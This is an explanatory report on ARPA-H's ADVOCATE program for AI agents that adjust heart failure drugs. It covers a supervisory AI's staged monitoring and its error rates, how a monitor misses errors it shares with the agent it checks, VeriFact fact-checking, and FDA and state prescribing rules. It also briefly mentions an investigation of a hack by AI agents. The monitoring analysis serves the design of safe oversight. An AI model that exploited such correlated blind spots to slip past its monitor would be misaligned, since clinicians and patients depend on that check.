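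The system's accuracy also depends on how the stages connect. If only suspicious cases move on to the next stage, the old note about throat swelling may never reach the auditing agent, since a normal dose of a common drug is not an outlier. If each of three stages forwarded 95% of the errors it received, the system would catch about 86% of them (0.95³). If any stage could raise an alarm by itself, the system would miss fewer errors but produce more false alarms. Three stages that each wrongly flagged 2% of good actions would together flag almost 6%, assuming their mistakes were independent.

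Sending everything to the auditing agent would be slow and expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation of a hack by AI agents in which the evaluation organization METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of a vast body of evidence, including about 1,300 agent transcripts. A call with a heart failure patient would give the auditor far less to read, but a thorough search of a long medical record still seems unlikely to fit within a one-second limit. Stanford could release ordinary replies after the quick checks and hold prescriptions for an audit, because a dose increase can wait an hour. But some ordinary replies also change treatment. If the agent tells Ruth to skip tonight's water pill, a correction an hour later may come too late.

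The rule-based stage should be the most predictable. The rules in *ClinGuard* are deterministic, so they behave much the same at different hospitals. But the system is a proof of concept, and its developers do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload.

### Checking text against the record

The closest published work to Stanford's claim-by-claim auditing also comes from Stanford, though its authors may not be part of the ADVOCATE team. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a hospital summary against the rest of the patient's record. An LLM splits the summary into separate statements and the record into separate facts. For each statement, the software retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and the LLM labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts.

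In one example, an AI wrote in a summary that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact rejected the statement after finding nursing notes showing that the intubation was for a procedure. A clinician could confirm this by reading two or three notes instead of the whole record.

The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from summaries by doctors and by an LLM. Three clinicians judged each statement, and a majority vote, with further review of disputed cases, produced the final answer. The results for the AI-written summaries were as follows:

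| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The safer reading of Chung and colleagues' results is that VeriFact is about as good at fact-checking as the average clinician. They suggest it is better, but their comparison favors VeriFact. They compared the system with a consensus and the clinicians with one another, and an individual usually agrees more with a consensus than with another individual. The figures for VeriFact are also the best of 72 configurations tried on the same data. Matching the average clinician is still impressive for a system built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that was modest even for its time.

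Clinicians disagreed most about statements that might be unsupported, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch. When at least one clinician considered a statement unsupported, agreement was only 31% to 34%, and close to zero after correction for chance. This selection is bound to lower agreement because it leaves out the easy cases. Even so, ADVOCATE's evaluator will have trouble showing that a supervisor is right 95% of the time if clinicians can't agree on which statements are wrong. The evaluator will need several clinicians for each case and a way to settle disputes.

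The clinicians in the study were also slow at this work, spending 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 judgments, or about two and a half minutes each. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims.

### What fact-checking leaves out

VeriFact checks only what the text contains, so it can't detect that a summary left out last week's potassium result. It also treats the medical record as true. If a doctor copied an outdated drug list from an old note, VeriFact could approve a statement based on that list.

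A claim must be extracted before it can be checked. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that LLMs differ widely in how well they split clinical notes into facts. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. Extraction can also create nonsense, as when VeriFact's LLM turned a list of tests and findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the patient's eyes.

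VeriFact performed much worse on summaries written by doctors, agreeing with the final answer on about 67% of sentences. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes, such as what patients told them at the bedside. A heart failure agent will constantly learn new things from patients, so Stanford's system will need the conversation, which ARPA-H plans to provide, as well as the record.

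The supervisor's hardest task is judging whether a treatment is wise. The dose in a proposal for Ruth could be wrong even if every fact is correct. In the NOHARM benchmark, an LLM graded treatment advice about as consistently as physicians did, but it had a list of possible actions that physicians had already rated for that case. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes a clinical agent called Hyperscribe, also relies on rubrics specific to each case. Nobody will have written a rubric for Ruth's call, so the supervisor will have to work out for itself what a good decision is.

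Hyperscribe's developers make part of the problem easier by limiting the agent to a fixed set of structured actions. ADVOCATE's developers could do the same, since an instruction such as "Raise sacubitril–valsartan to 97/103 mg" is much easier to check than a paragraph of advice.

Newer models should also be better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best AI checkers of policy research went from catching about 30% of errors to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% comes from tests with a single error, and an error in a policy paper is different from a missed symptom. But the rapid progress makes high sensitivity look achievable for a medical supervisory agent too. Higher sensitivity does not solve the separate problem of false alarms.

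### 285 errors caught and 485 false alarms

If an agent takes 10,000 actions and makes serious errors in 3% of them, it makes 300 errors and takes 9,700 acceptable actions. A supervisor with 95% sensitivity catches 285 of the errors and misses 15. If its specificity is also 95%, it wrongly flags 485 of the acceptable actions (5%). It therefore raises 770 alerts, of which 37% correspond to serious errors (285 ÷ 770).

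The table shows what happens when the agent or the supervisor improves:

| Serious error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 95% | 15 | 485 | 37% |
| 3% | 99% | 95% | 3 | 485 | 38% |
| 3% | 95% | 99% | 15 | 97 | 75% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 95% | 1 | 499 | 4% |

Higher sensitivity protects patients but hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, which depends mainly on specificity. The last two rows show that this share falls as the agent gets safer, because the supervisor has fewer errors to find but raises just as many false alarms.

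The performance in the first row would still be a large improvement over reviewing every action. With one action per patient per week, 1,000 patients would produce 77 alerts a week. At five minutes each, the alerts would take about six and a half hours to review, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 actions. If the 3% serious error rate applied to each weekly conversation and errors were independent, catching 95% of them would cut the share of patients with at least one uncaught serious error in six months from about 55% to about 4%.

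These savings depend on how many outputs the supervisor checks. If each call contained five outputs that could trigger an alert, 1,000 patients would produce 385 alerts a week, which would take 32 hours to review. Most patients would also experience delays, because even a patient whom the agent treated correctly every week for six months would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁶). A day's wait for a dose increase is harmless, but a clinic that took two weeks to answer its alerts would bring back the delays that ADVOCATE is meant to end.

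Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones. If clinicians dismissed one in five real alerts, 57 of the 285 caught errors would still reach patients, raising the total from 15 to 72. That seems unlikely when more than a third of alerts are real, because clinicians would find real danger often enough to keep reading. It's much more likely when only 4% are real. A very safe agent therefore needs a supervisor with very high specificity, or clinicians will stop paying attention to the alerts.

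Stanford's staged design could help if the auditing agent reviews alerts before a clinician sees them. If it removed 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 2% of the real ones, the clinician would see 376 alerts instead of 770 for every 10,000 actions, and 74% of them would be real. However, the system would miss about six more errors.

### When both systems make the same mistake

All these calculations assume the supervisor catches every kind of error equally well. It may be much worse at catching mistakes it would have made itself.

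Suppose a fifth of the agent's 300 errors come from a weakness that the supervisor shares, and the supervisor catches only 20% of those. If it still catches 95% of the rest, it stops 240 errors and misses 60, four times the 15 it would miss if it caught 95% of all errors. The number of false alarms would not change, so clinicians would see almost nothing unusual.

The Athens study of heart failure prescribing gives some reason to worry that a supervisory agent would miss errors it shares with the agent it checks. Physicians withheld an MRA from 28 of the 100 patients, while the free version of ChatGPT would have withheld it from 7 and the guideline-based system from 6. Together the two systems would have withheld it from at most 13 patients, so both would have given the drug to at least 15 of the 28. If one system had supervised the other, it probably would not have objected in those cases.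 Not all 15 were necessarily errors, since the doctors may have been too cautious. But both systems would have withheld the drug much less often than the doctors did, even though only one of them retrieved guidelines.

For this reason, ARPA-H wants Stanford to train the supervisor separately, and it required bidders for both kinds of agent to submit technically independent proposals. Stanford has no patient-facing agent in the competition, so it has no product of its own to protect.

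Separate organizations could still build the agent and its supervisor on the same foundation model, so the two might not be independent. ARPA-H's solicitation does not appear to prohibit this. Every team has to start from an existing foundation model, and only a few companies make the strongest ones. UpDoc is partnered with OpenAI and Microsoft, while Stanford does not appear to have named its model.

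Other parts of the program also tend to make the agent and the supervisor more alike. Both will learn from records and clinician feedback at the same health systems. If those clinicians tend to leave older patients on low doses, both could learn to treat that as normal. ARPA-H also wants the teams to integrate their technologies into a single product. Some overlap is necessary, because a supervisor that had never seen a hospital's records would raise too many false alarms.

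A supervisory agent can sometimes catch errors even when it uses the same model as the agent it checks. VeriFact used the same LLM to write the summaries and to check them, and it matched the clinicians' final answer as often as clinicians matched each other. It could compare each statement with the patient's record. However, Chung and colleagues did not test other LLMs as judges, so their study can't show whether a different model would have caught more of the errors.

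Independence from the agent would probably help the supervisor most when it interprets what patients say. Suppose the agent's LLM records 1% of the facts from a call wrongly, and the supervisor interprets the call separately with the same error rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same fact once in 10,000 facts. If the supervisor repeats half of the agent's mistakes, both will be wrong once in 200. This is a good reason to use a different model for the supervisor's interpretation. It is also a reason to give the supervisor the recording as well as the agent's notes, which might already describe Ruth's blackout as a dizzy spell.

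Choosing a different model would not help when both systems receive the same bad information. If Ruth never mentions the blackout, or her blood pressure cuff reads 15 points too high, the agent will recommend the wrong dose and the supervisor will approve it.

### One supervisor and no rival

ADVOCATE will compare up to three ways of treating patients, but Stanford is the only team building a supervisory agent, so there will be no other design to compare it with. If Stanford's system catches 90% of errors, the program won't show whether a simpler or quite different design would have caught 95%.

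The evaluator could make up for some of this by testing parts of the pipeline separately. It could run the rules without the auditing agent, or replace the auditing agent's LLM with one from another company, and compare the results on the same cases. If the rules alone caught nearly as many errors, hospitals could save the cost of the third stage. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the public collection of statements and clinicians' judgments from the VeriFact study, is a ready-made test of fact-checking, although it covers intensive care, not heart failure at home.

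The easiest way to test a supervisor is to insert mistakes, such as a tenfold dose or a forbidden drug combination, into good treatment plans. But a supervisor could catch all of those and still miss the agents' real mistakes. The evaluator should also have cardiologists identify errors that the three agents actually make, and measure what percentage of each agent's errors the supervisor catches. A much lower rate for one agent could mean that the supervisor has the same weaknesses as that agent.

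The randomized trials will compare patients who have the agent with patients in usual care. They won't include a group that has the agent but no supervisor, so they can't show how much harm the supervisor prevents. Such a group would be hard to justify ethically.

Missed errors will be especially hard to count once the system is treating patients. In the example of 10,000 actions, 9,230 raise no alert, and 15 of those are serious errors. A clinician who reread 600 of the 9,230 at random would expect to find about one serious error. Hospitals could instead check actions that were followed by an emergency visit or a bad blood test to see whether the supervisor should have stopped them. This would find more errors with less reading but would overlook those that happened to do no harm.

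Publishing the supervisor's code would let outsiders look for failures too. Other researchers could run their own heart failure cases through Stanford's system and compare it with the rival designs that ARPA-H did not fund. ARPA-H strongly prefers open-source proposals for this part of the program. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the agency had not required open source but that it "would be really nice".

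## What FDA authorization would require

An AI agent that changes heart failure prescriptions is a medical device under US law, so a company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Any company still in ADVOCATE has to apply by about September 2028, before the randomized trials have produced results. The FDA may therefore have to decide based on simulated consultations and small clinical studies. For years it has let software adjust insulin without a clinician's approval, but as of September 2026 it reported no authorized device that used generative AI.

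### When software becomes a medical device

US law defines a medical device by what its maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease generally counts as a device, even if it runs on an ordinary phone. In 2016, Congress exempted some kinds of software, including administrative software, wellness apps and certain programs that advise clinicians.

Programs of the last kind, known as clinical decision support, are exempt from FDA review only if they advise a health professional, let that person check the reasons for the advice, and don't analyze medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance for some tools that give a clinician a single recommendation. Software that tells patients which medicines to take still isn't exempt.

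An ADVOCATE agent would do some things that need authorization and others that don't:

| What the agent does for Ruth | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Reminds her of a blood test | Not a device |
| Gives general advice about eating less salt | Not a device |
| Shows her cardiologist a suggested dose, with reasons | Exempt if it meets every condition for decision support |
| Tells her to take a higher dose | Device |
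| Sends the pharmacy a new prescription | Device |

The third row resembles the system Kaiser Permanente describes, which helps physicians make decisions. But ARPA-H also wants the agents to use electrocardiograms from wearables, and that could disqualify even this version from the exemption.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that companies keep most generative AI tools in areas that don't trigger device rules because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," whereas ADVOCATE pays companies to go first. According to Fierce Healthcare, Warraich, who used to work at the FDA, chose a high-risk use that falls clearly under the agency's authority so that the result would set a precedent.

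### Clearance, De Novo and premarket approval

The FDA has three main routes to market:

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called a predicate, is already on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate |
| De Novo request | No predicate exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special controls for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
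| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as particular tests, warnings or follow-up studies. For a heart failure agent, they could require a recent potassium result before any dose increase, or a working supervisor.

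ARPA-H requires a "first-of-its-kind" application, and Atman Health has said it will file a De Novo request. That route depends on the FDA agreeing that special controls can manage the risk. This looks realistic because the FDA treats insulin-dosing software as moderate-risk, even though a wrong insulin dose can kill a patient, as a wrong potassium decision can. If the FDA decided that special controls weren't enough, the company would need premarket approval, which would probably require trial results it wouldn't have by the deadline.

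The first agent authorized through a De Novo request could serve as a predicate, so competitors could seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their agents were equivalent to it. If the FDA authorized the first agent on thin evidence, later ones might not need much more.

### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

UpDoc already sells software that changes insulin doses, which might seem to offer an easier route to authorization. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The software gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, following a plan set by a clinician. The agency classed it as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally named for software that predicts lung function.

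UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin program from Hygieia. Both programs compare recent blood sugar readings with a target and calculate the next dose. UpDoc's program lets patients report their readings by voice or chat. It limits each dose change to 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. The clinician also sets a wait of 3 to 10 days between increases, depending on the insulin. UpDoc tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing.

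An ADVOCATE agent has to work out when a symptom such as dizziness matters. The insulin software doesn't interpret symptoms, according to the FDA summary. Patients report whether they have any, and if the clinician's plan doesn't cover one, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. That precaution is sensible for insulin, but people with heart failure are often tired, breathless or dizzy. A system that locked whenever Ruth mentioned something outside the plan could send her to a doctor most weeks.

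UpDoc's heart failure agent would also treat a different disease with different drugs, so its insulin product is unlikely to work as the predicate. Shrestha similarly thinks that a conversational layer around fixed, narrow logic can fit the 510(k) route, while open-ended diagnosis or a free choice of treatment may need a De Novo request.

### Is there an LLM in the cleared product?

UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its platform. The company described it as the first medical device software with patient-facing LLMs, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. The FDA's clearance letter and two technical summaries don't mention an LLM. They describe a "Conversation Service", which could contain an LLM or use older speech software.

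Three months after UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. An LLM is generative AI, so this seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement.

Both could be true if the department doesn't count a device as generative when the LLM only collects information and fixed rules compute the dose. UpDoc could also have added the LLM later. Shrestha also raises the possibility that the June announcement referred to a newer clearance, although the article's headline calls the LLM "confirmed".

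The records so far show that the FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, but not that it examined how well an LLM interprets what they say. The agency's public list of AI devices doesn't answer that question either. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, including LLMs, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

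### Earlier software that acts without a clinician

The FDA has authorized autonomous AI before. In 2018, it authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through a De Novo request. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without an eye doctor reading the images. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, names it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

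Insulin software goes further because it gives the treatment. SmartAdjust, from the pump maker Insulet, reads a glucose sensor and can change the insulin flow every five minutes without a clinician approving each change. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route as an automated glycemic controller. In 2024, it became the first such system cleared for type 2 diabetes.

| Software | What it does by itself | Route | Clinical evidence before authorization |
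|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | De Novo | 900 patients at ten primary care sites |
| SmartAdjust, for type 2 diabetes | Adjusts insulin every few minutes | 510(k) | A 13-week study of nearly 300 adults |
| UpDoc's insulin product | Calculates insulin doses within a clinician's plan | 510(k) | None |
| A future ADVOCATE agent | Changes several heart failure drugs | Probably De Novo | Small studies, plus simulated patients |

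The makers of IDx-DR and SmartAdjust tested their products on real patients. UpDoc could skip that testing because its product closely resembled one already on the market, but a heart failure agent has no such predecessor.

SmartAdjust also gets fast feedback. If it gives too much insulin, the sensor shows falling glucose within the hour, and the software can cut the flow. If an agent raises Ruth's spironolactone, a dangerous potassium level may not be detected until her next blood test. The insulin precedents show that the FDA will accept automatic dosing when feedback is fast and the rules are narrow, but they are a much weaker guide to how it would treat a drug whose harm appears only in a laboratory result.

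### Generative AI on the market through TEMPO

Several generative AI products have an FDA breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue but isn't authorization. One is Cognita's model for reading chest X-rays. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% gain in reading efficiency, based on preliminary data. Aidoc and Modella AI also have designations for tools that work with X-rays and pathology images.

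The FDA doesn't appear to have announced a generative AI authorization since the department's statement in September. Aidoc received clearance in 2026 for a triage tool built on a foundation model, but such a model can sort scans by urgency without generating text.

A pilot program called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets some companies sell products before authorization. The FDA doesn't enforce its premarket requirements against participants while they collect data on real patients. The data are meant to support a later 510(k) or De Novo application. One participant is Limbic, whose product Unpacked provides cognitive behavioral therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to the consultancy Innolitics, Unpacked appears to be the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work in the US under this kind of arrangement.

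Innolitics also infers that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to allow Unpacked onto the market. That may be true, but deciding not to enforce a rule is different from finding a product safe and effective. An agent could reach patients sooner through TEMPO, and the resulting data could help with an application for authorization. TEMPO alone wouldn't satisfy ADVOCATE, because ARPA-H excludes technologies that aren't being developed for authorization.

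### Would ADVOCATE's agent be the world's first?

Tempus already has three FDA-cleared AI electrocardiogram tools. ARPA-H is therefore wrong, read literally, when it calls ADVOCATE the world's first bid to build "an FDA-authorized clinical AI for cardiovascular care" in the headline of its September announcement.

Below the headline, ARPA-H makes a narrower claim, saying it wants to create the first reliable, FDA-authorized clinical *agentic* system that works around the clock as a member of the care team. UpDoc's insulin product comes close, since it talks with patients at home and changes their doses. But it handles only one type of drug, follows a plan set in advance, and doesn't interpret symptoms or coordinate care.

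No company is known to have FDA authorization for a generative AI agent that manages heart failure drugs, but that could change before 2028. The FDA keeps pending applications confidential, so a company outside the program could already be ahead. Limbic or another TEMPO participant could also win the first authorization for generative AI in a different field, in which case ADVOCATE's agent would be the first only in heart care.

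### Atman's path to a filing

Atman has the clearest published regulatory schedule of the three companies. According to the statement Hodson published, it plans to consult the FDA during the first year, apply for an Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) at month 12 and file its De Novo request within 24 months, after a shadow-mode study at a single center. The table combines these steps with ARPA-H's, counting months from the September 2026 awards.

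| Month | Approximate date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Until September 2027 | Atman consults the FDA |
| 9–11 | June to August 2027 | First evaluation, with synthetic patients |
| 12 | September 2027 | Atman applies for an IDE; ARPA-H decides which teams continue |
| 18 | March 2028 | All teams have held formal FDA meetings; health systems begin IDE studies |
| 21–23 | June to August 2028 | Second evaluation, against cardiologists |
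| 24 | September 2028 | Deadline for the filing |
| 27 | December 2028 | Latest start for the randomized trials |
| 29–35 | February to August 2029 | Likely FDA decision, if it meets its usual target |
| 39 | December 2029 | Program ends |

The early consultations, which the FDA calls pre-submissions, let a company ask whether its planned studies would be adequate. The answers don't bind the agency, but they can keep a company from running the wrong study. ARPA-H also expects companies to submit 513(g) requests to find out how the FDA would classify their products. Atman would want that answer early because its whole schedule depends on De Novo being available.

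ARPA-H has unusual access to the FDA. It promises to arrange early and frequent contact, and the law allows it to reimburse the FDA for work that speeds up development, according to Fierce Healthcare. This should reduce misunderstandings. But both agencies belong to the same department, and ARPA-H has publicly promised an authorized product, so the FDA's reviewers will need to be free to reject it.

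If a study carries significant risk, the FDA has 30 days to object to an IDE application, and the hospital's ethics board must also approve the study. The randomized trials would probably need an IDE too, because they are due to start before the FDA is likely to decide on the filing.

The FDA aims to decide most De Novo requests within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for a company's answers. That wait can add as many as 180 days, which is why the table gives a range of February to August 2029. Even the later date is four months before the program ends, so the decision could easily come before the main trial results.

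### How much a small IDE study could show

If the FDA accepted Atman's IDE application in October 2027, and the company set aside two months to prepare its filing, it would have about nine months for a study. With 90 days of follow-up for each patient, six months would remain for enrollment. A study that began in March 2028, in line with ARPA-H's general timeline, would have about one month for enrollment.

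A few hundred patients would be enough to show whether the agent raises doses, but showing that it prevents deaths and readmissions would take more patients and six months of follow-up, even if the agent worked as well as the doctors in STRONG-HF.

Safety would be just as hard to establish. If about 16% of patients in each group had a serious adverse event within 90 days, as in STRONG-HF, a study with 140 patients per group would estimate the difference between the groups with a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points. Ruling out an increase of 5 points would take about 840 patients per group.

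The shadow-mode study could cover many more decisions and reveal obvious mistakes, but it couldn't show how patients respond to the agent's doses. The filing could also include the evaluator's data, although the second evaluation ends only a month before the deadline. Together, these studies could show that the agent reasons well, raises patients' doses and causes no frequent, severe harm, but not that it keeps people out of the hospital.

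In September 2028, a company would have little evidence about hospital stays or deaths, so it would do better to ask for something narrow, such as permission to adjust named drugs within limits set by a clinician, than to claim that its agent improves outcomes.

### The case for authorizing before the trials report

The FDA is considering a similar trade, in which it would accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. This is one of the ideas in a discussion paper on generative AI devices that the agency published on 18 August 2026 and announced in a press release (FDA, 2026). The paper has 26 questions for the public and is not formal guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

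Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists several kinds of monitoring the FDA is considering. Companies could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. ARPA-H has given Stanford the job of developing such an agent.

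The approach in the FDA's paper would rate software's risk on two criteria, according to the law firm Covington (2026): how strongly the software directs a decision or acts by itself, and how serious a wrong output would be. An agent that changes a patient's heart failure drugs rates high on both, so even under this approach it is a poor candidate for light testing before sale.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to premarket review. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the approach is loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. A company would first run benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical use. ADVOCATE's evaluations and IDE studies fit this plan quite well, but the comparison with clinicians points to a weakness in the program's schedule. A US cardiologist typically spends about six years after medical school treating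 patients under supervision. An agent can see far more cases in a month than a trainee can, but in shadow mode it never deals with the results of its own decisions.

The best argument for an early decision is that waiting also harms patients. Suppose 100,000 people who have just left the hospital could use the agent a year sooner. If it worked half as well as STRONG-HF's doctors, it would prevent about 4,000 deaths or readmissions. If it did no good and raised serious adverse events by 1 percentage point, it would injure about 1,000 people. On those numbers, early access would be worthwhile if the agent had more than a 20% chance of working.

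### The case for waiting

A small IDE study couldn't rule out a larger harm, such as an increase of 5 points. That increase would injure 5,000 people, and by the same calculation the agent would then need a 56% chance of working. A larger study before authorization would be valuable mainly because it could rule out a harm of that size.

Monitoring after sale is also a weak substitute for a trial in heart failure. If serious adverse events rose from 16 to 19 per 100 patients, a hospital couldn't tell whether the agent caused the extra three or the patients were sicker. Monitoring can catch a tenfold dosing error or a missed emergency, but without a similar group of patients who don't use the agent, it can't easily detect a small rise in common events or show that the agent doesn't help.

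Authorization could damage the trials too. Once hospitals could buy the agent, some patients assigned to usual care might start using it, and other patients might refuse to be randomized. A company with a product on sale would also have less reason to want a rigorous result.

A reasonable middle course would be for the FDA to authorize the agent for narrow use, with mandatory blood tests and limits set by a clinician, and require the company to report the trial results by a fixed date. The FDA could also wait, since the trials are due to finish only four to ten months after the expected decision. Waiting seems better for an agent that raises doses without a clinician's approval, because a small study can reveal little about serious harm. The case for authorizing the agent before the trials finish is much stronger if a clinician approves each increase.

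Outside groups have mostly argued about the general framework. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them, and warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and has not yet turned the paper into guidance.

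### Updating an authorized agent

A company normally needs a new authorization to make significant changes to a device. A Predetermined Change Control Plan lets the company agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and issued another version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August version. The guidance covers all three routes to market.

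UpDoc's plan for its insulin product shows what the FDA will accept. The company may add new insulins, languages and ways to enter data, and may update dosing ranges when clinical guidelines change, but it may not alter the core clinical decision-making. It needs a new clearance for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety.

A similar plan would suit a heart failure agent with written rules. Atman could list the potassium limit for starting an MRA as a rule that may change with the guidelines. A switch to a new LLM is harder to describe in advance, because it could change the agent's answer to almost any question. The agent would probably have to repeat its original tests, and it could pass them and still make new mistakes.

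A device company that builds its agent on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, because the other firm could update or withdraw it. In its paper, the FDA asks how to handle such updates. It also proposes confidential "master files", in which model developers could voluntarily give the agency information that they don't want to share with their customers, as MedTech Dive reports.

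ARPA-H wants remote updates during the trials, so the FDA could be reviewing the version filed in September 2028 while hospitals test one from spring 2029. A company could avoid this by freezing the dosing logic and the LLM until the FDA decides, and limiting updates to things like wording and appointment reminders.

### What MDDT qualification would allow

The supervisory agent is on a different path. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT), a method or tool that companies can use to evaluate devices. One existing example is a questionnaire that measures how heart failure affects patients' daily lives. A company that uses the questionnaire as intended doesn't have to prove again that it is a sound measure.

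If the FDA qualified Stanford's system for counting an agent's errors, a company could include those counts in its application and the FDA would accept the method. The company would still have to show that its agent was safe enough. Qualification would not give permission to market either the agent being tested or the supervisor.

The supervisor would also block prescriptions in hospitals. Wrongly blocking Ruth's dose increase would affect her treatment, so that function would probably need authorization as a device. The simplest solution would be for each company to include the supervisor in its own application. But the FDA would then be authorizing the agent and supervisor together, and a hospital couldn't freely replace the supervisor.

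The FDA also qualifies a tool for a stated use. ARPA-H wants a supervisor that works for any disease, but Stanford will mostly have tested it on heart failure. Data on missed potassium results would not show that the supervisor can recognize a bad cancer treatment, so the FDA would probably want new evidence for each major extension of its use.

The 24-month deadline in the September announcement applies only to the patient-facing agents, so an agent could finish its FDA review before the supervisor has received any qualification. In that case, the agent's maker would have to prove in its own filing that the supervisor works, or offer hospitals a version in which clinicians still check the doses.

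## Prescribing authority, liability and payment

The FDA can let a company sell an AI agent, but only a state can license someone to prescribe, and no state appears to have given software such a license. Lawmakers also haven't decided who must compensate a patient harmed by an autonomous agent. Medicare has no standard payment for an agent's work. ARPA-H expects savings of $28 billion a year, probably more than hospitals spend on all the country's heart failure admissions, but it has not explained the estimate.

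### Why FDA authorization is not a license to prescribe

Under federal drug law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". States license physicians and let nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribe under conditions that vary by state. An FDA-authorized agent would be a legal product, but it couldn't send Ruth's pharmacy a new prescription on its own authority.

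Doctronic's pilot has Utah's permission but not the FDA's, whereas an ADVOCATE agent could get FDA authorization and still lack permission from any state. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the software is a medical device under FDA guidance, and notes that the agency has not commented publicly on the pilot.

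There are several ways an agent could change a dose legally:

| How Ruth's dose changes | Who prescribes, in law | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a dose and a clinician signs the order | The clinician | Ordinary practice |
| A clinician orders the drug with a dose range and a written protocol, and the agent picks the dose | Arguably the clinician | UpDoc's insulin software works this way; untested for heart failure drugs |
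| A state relaxes its rules for a pilot | The AI, under an agreement with the state | Utah allows it for renewals and mild acne |
| A state licenses the agent | The agent | No known example |

The protocol route fits ARPA-H's plan best, since a doctor would "prescribe" the agent to the patient. Nurses and pharmacists already adjust some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, under protocols that a physician has approved. But the laws that allow this were generally written with human clinicians in mind, and a medical board could object that adjusting several interacting drugs leaves too much judgment to software. Written rules like Atman's would help, because a physician can read them before signing.

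State prescribing law also affects the trials, because an Investigational Device Exemption wouldn't change it. Duke's and Kaiser Permanente's hospitals are in California, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Louisiana and the Washington area, and none are in Utah. The simplest arrangement that works in all those places is to have a clinician sign each prescription change, but then the trials wouldn't test autonomous prescribing.

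### The Healthy Technology Act of 2025

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238, a bill that would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law. According to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an AI could count as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorized it to prescribe "the drug involved" and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the AI.

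The bill alone would not allow an AI to prescribe in any state. ADVOCATE's companies are already seeking FDA authorization, but they would also need to persuade state legislatures, one by one, to allow AI prescribing. Utah's pilots rest on agreements under a general law that lets a state office relax other rules, and a court might not accept such an agreement as the "statute" the bill requires before an AI could prescribe carvedilol.

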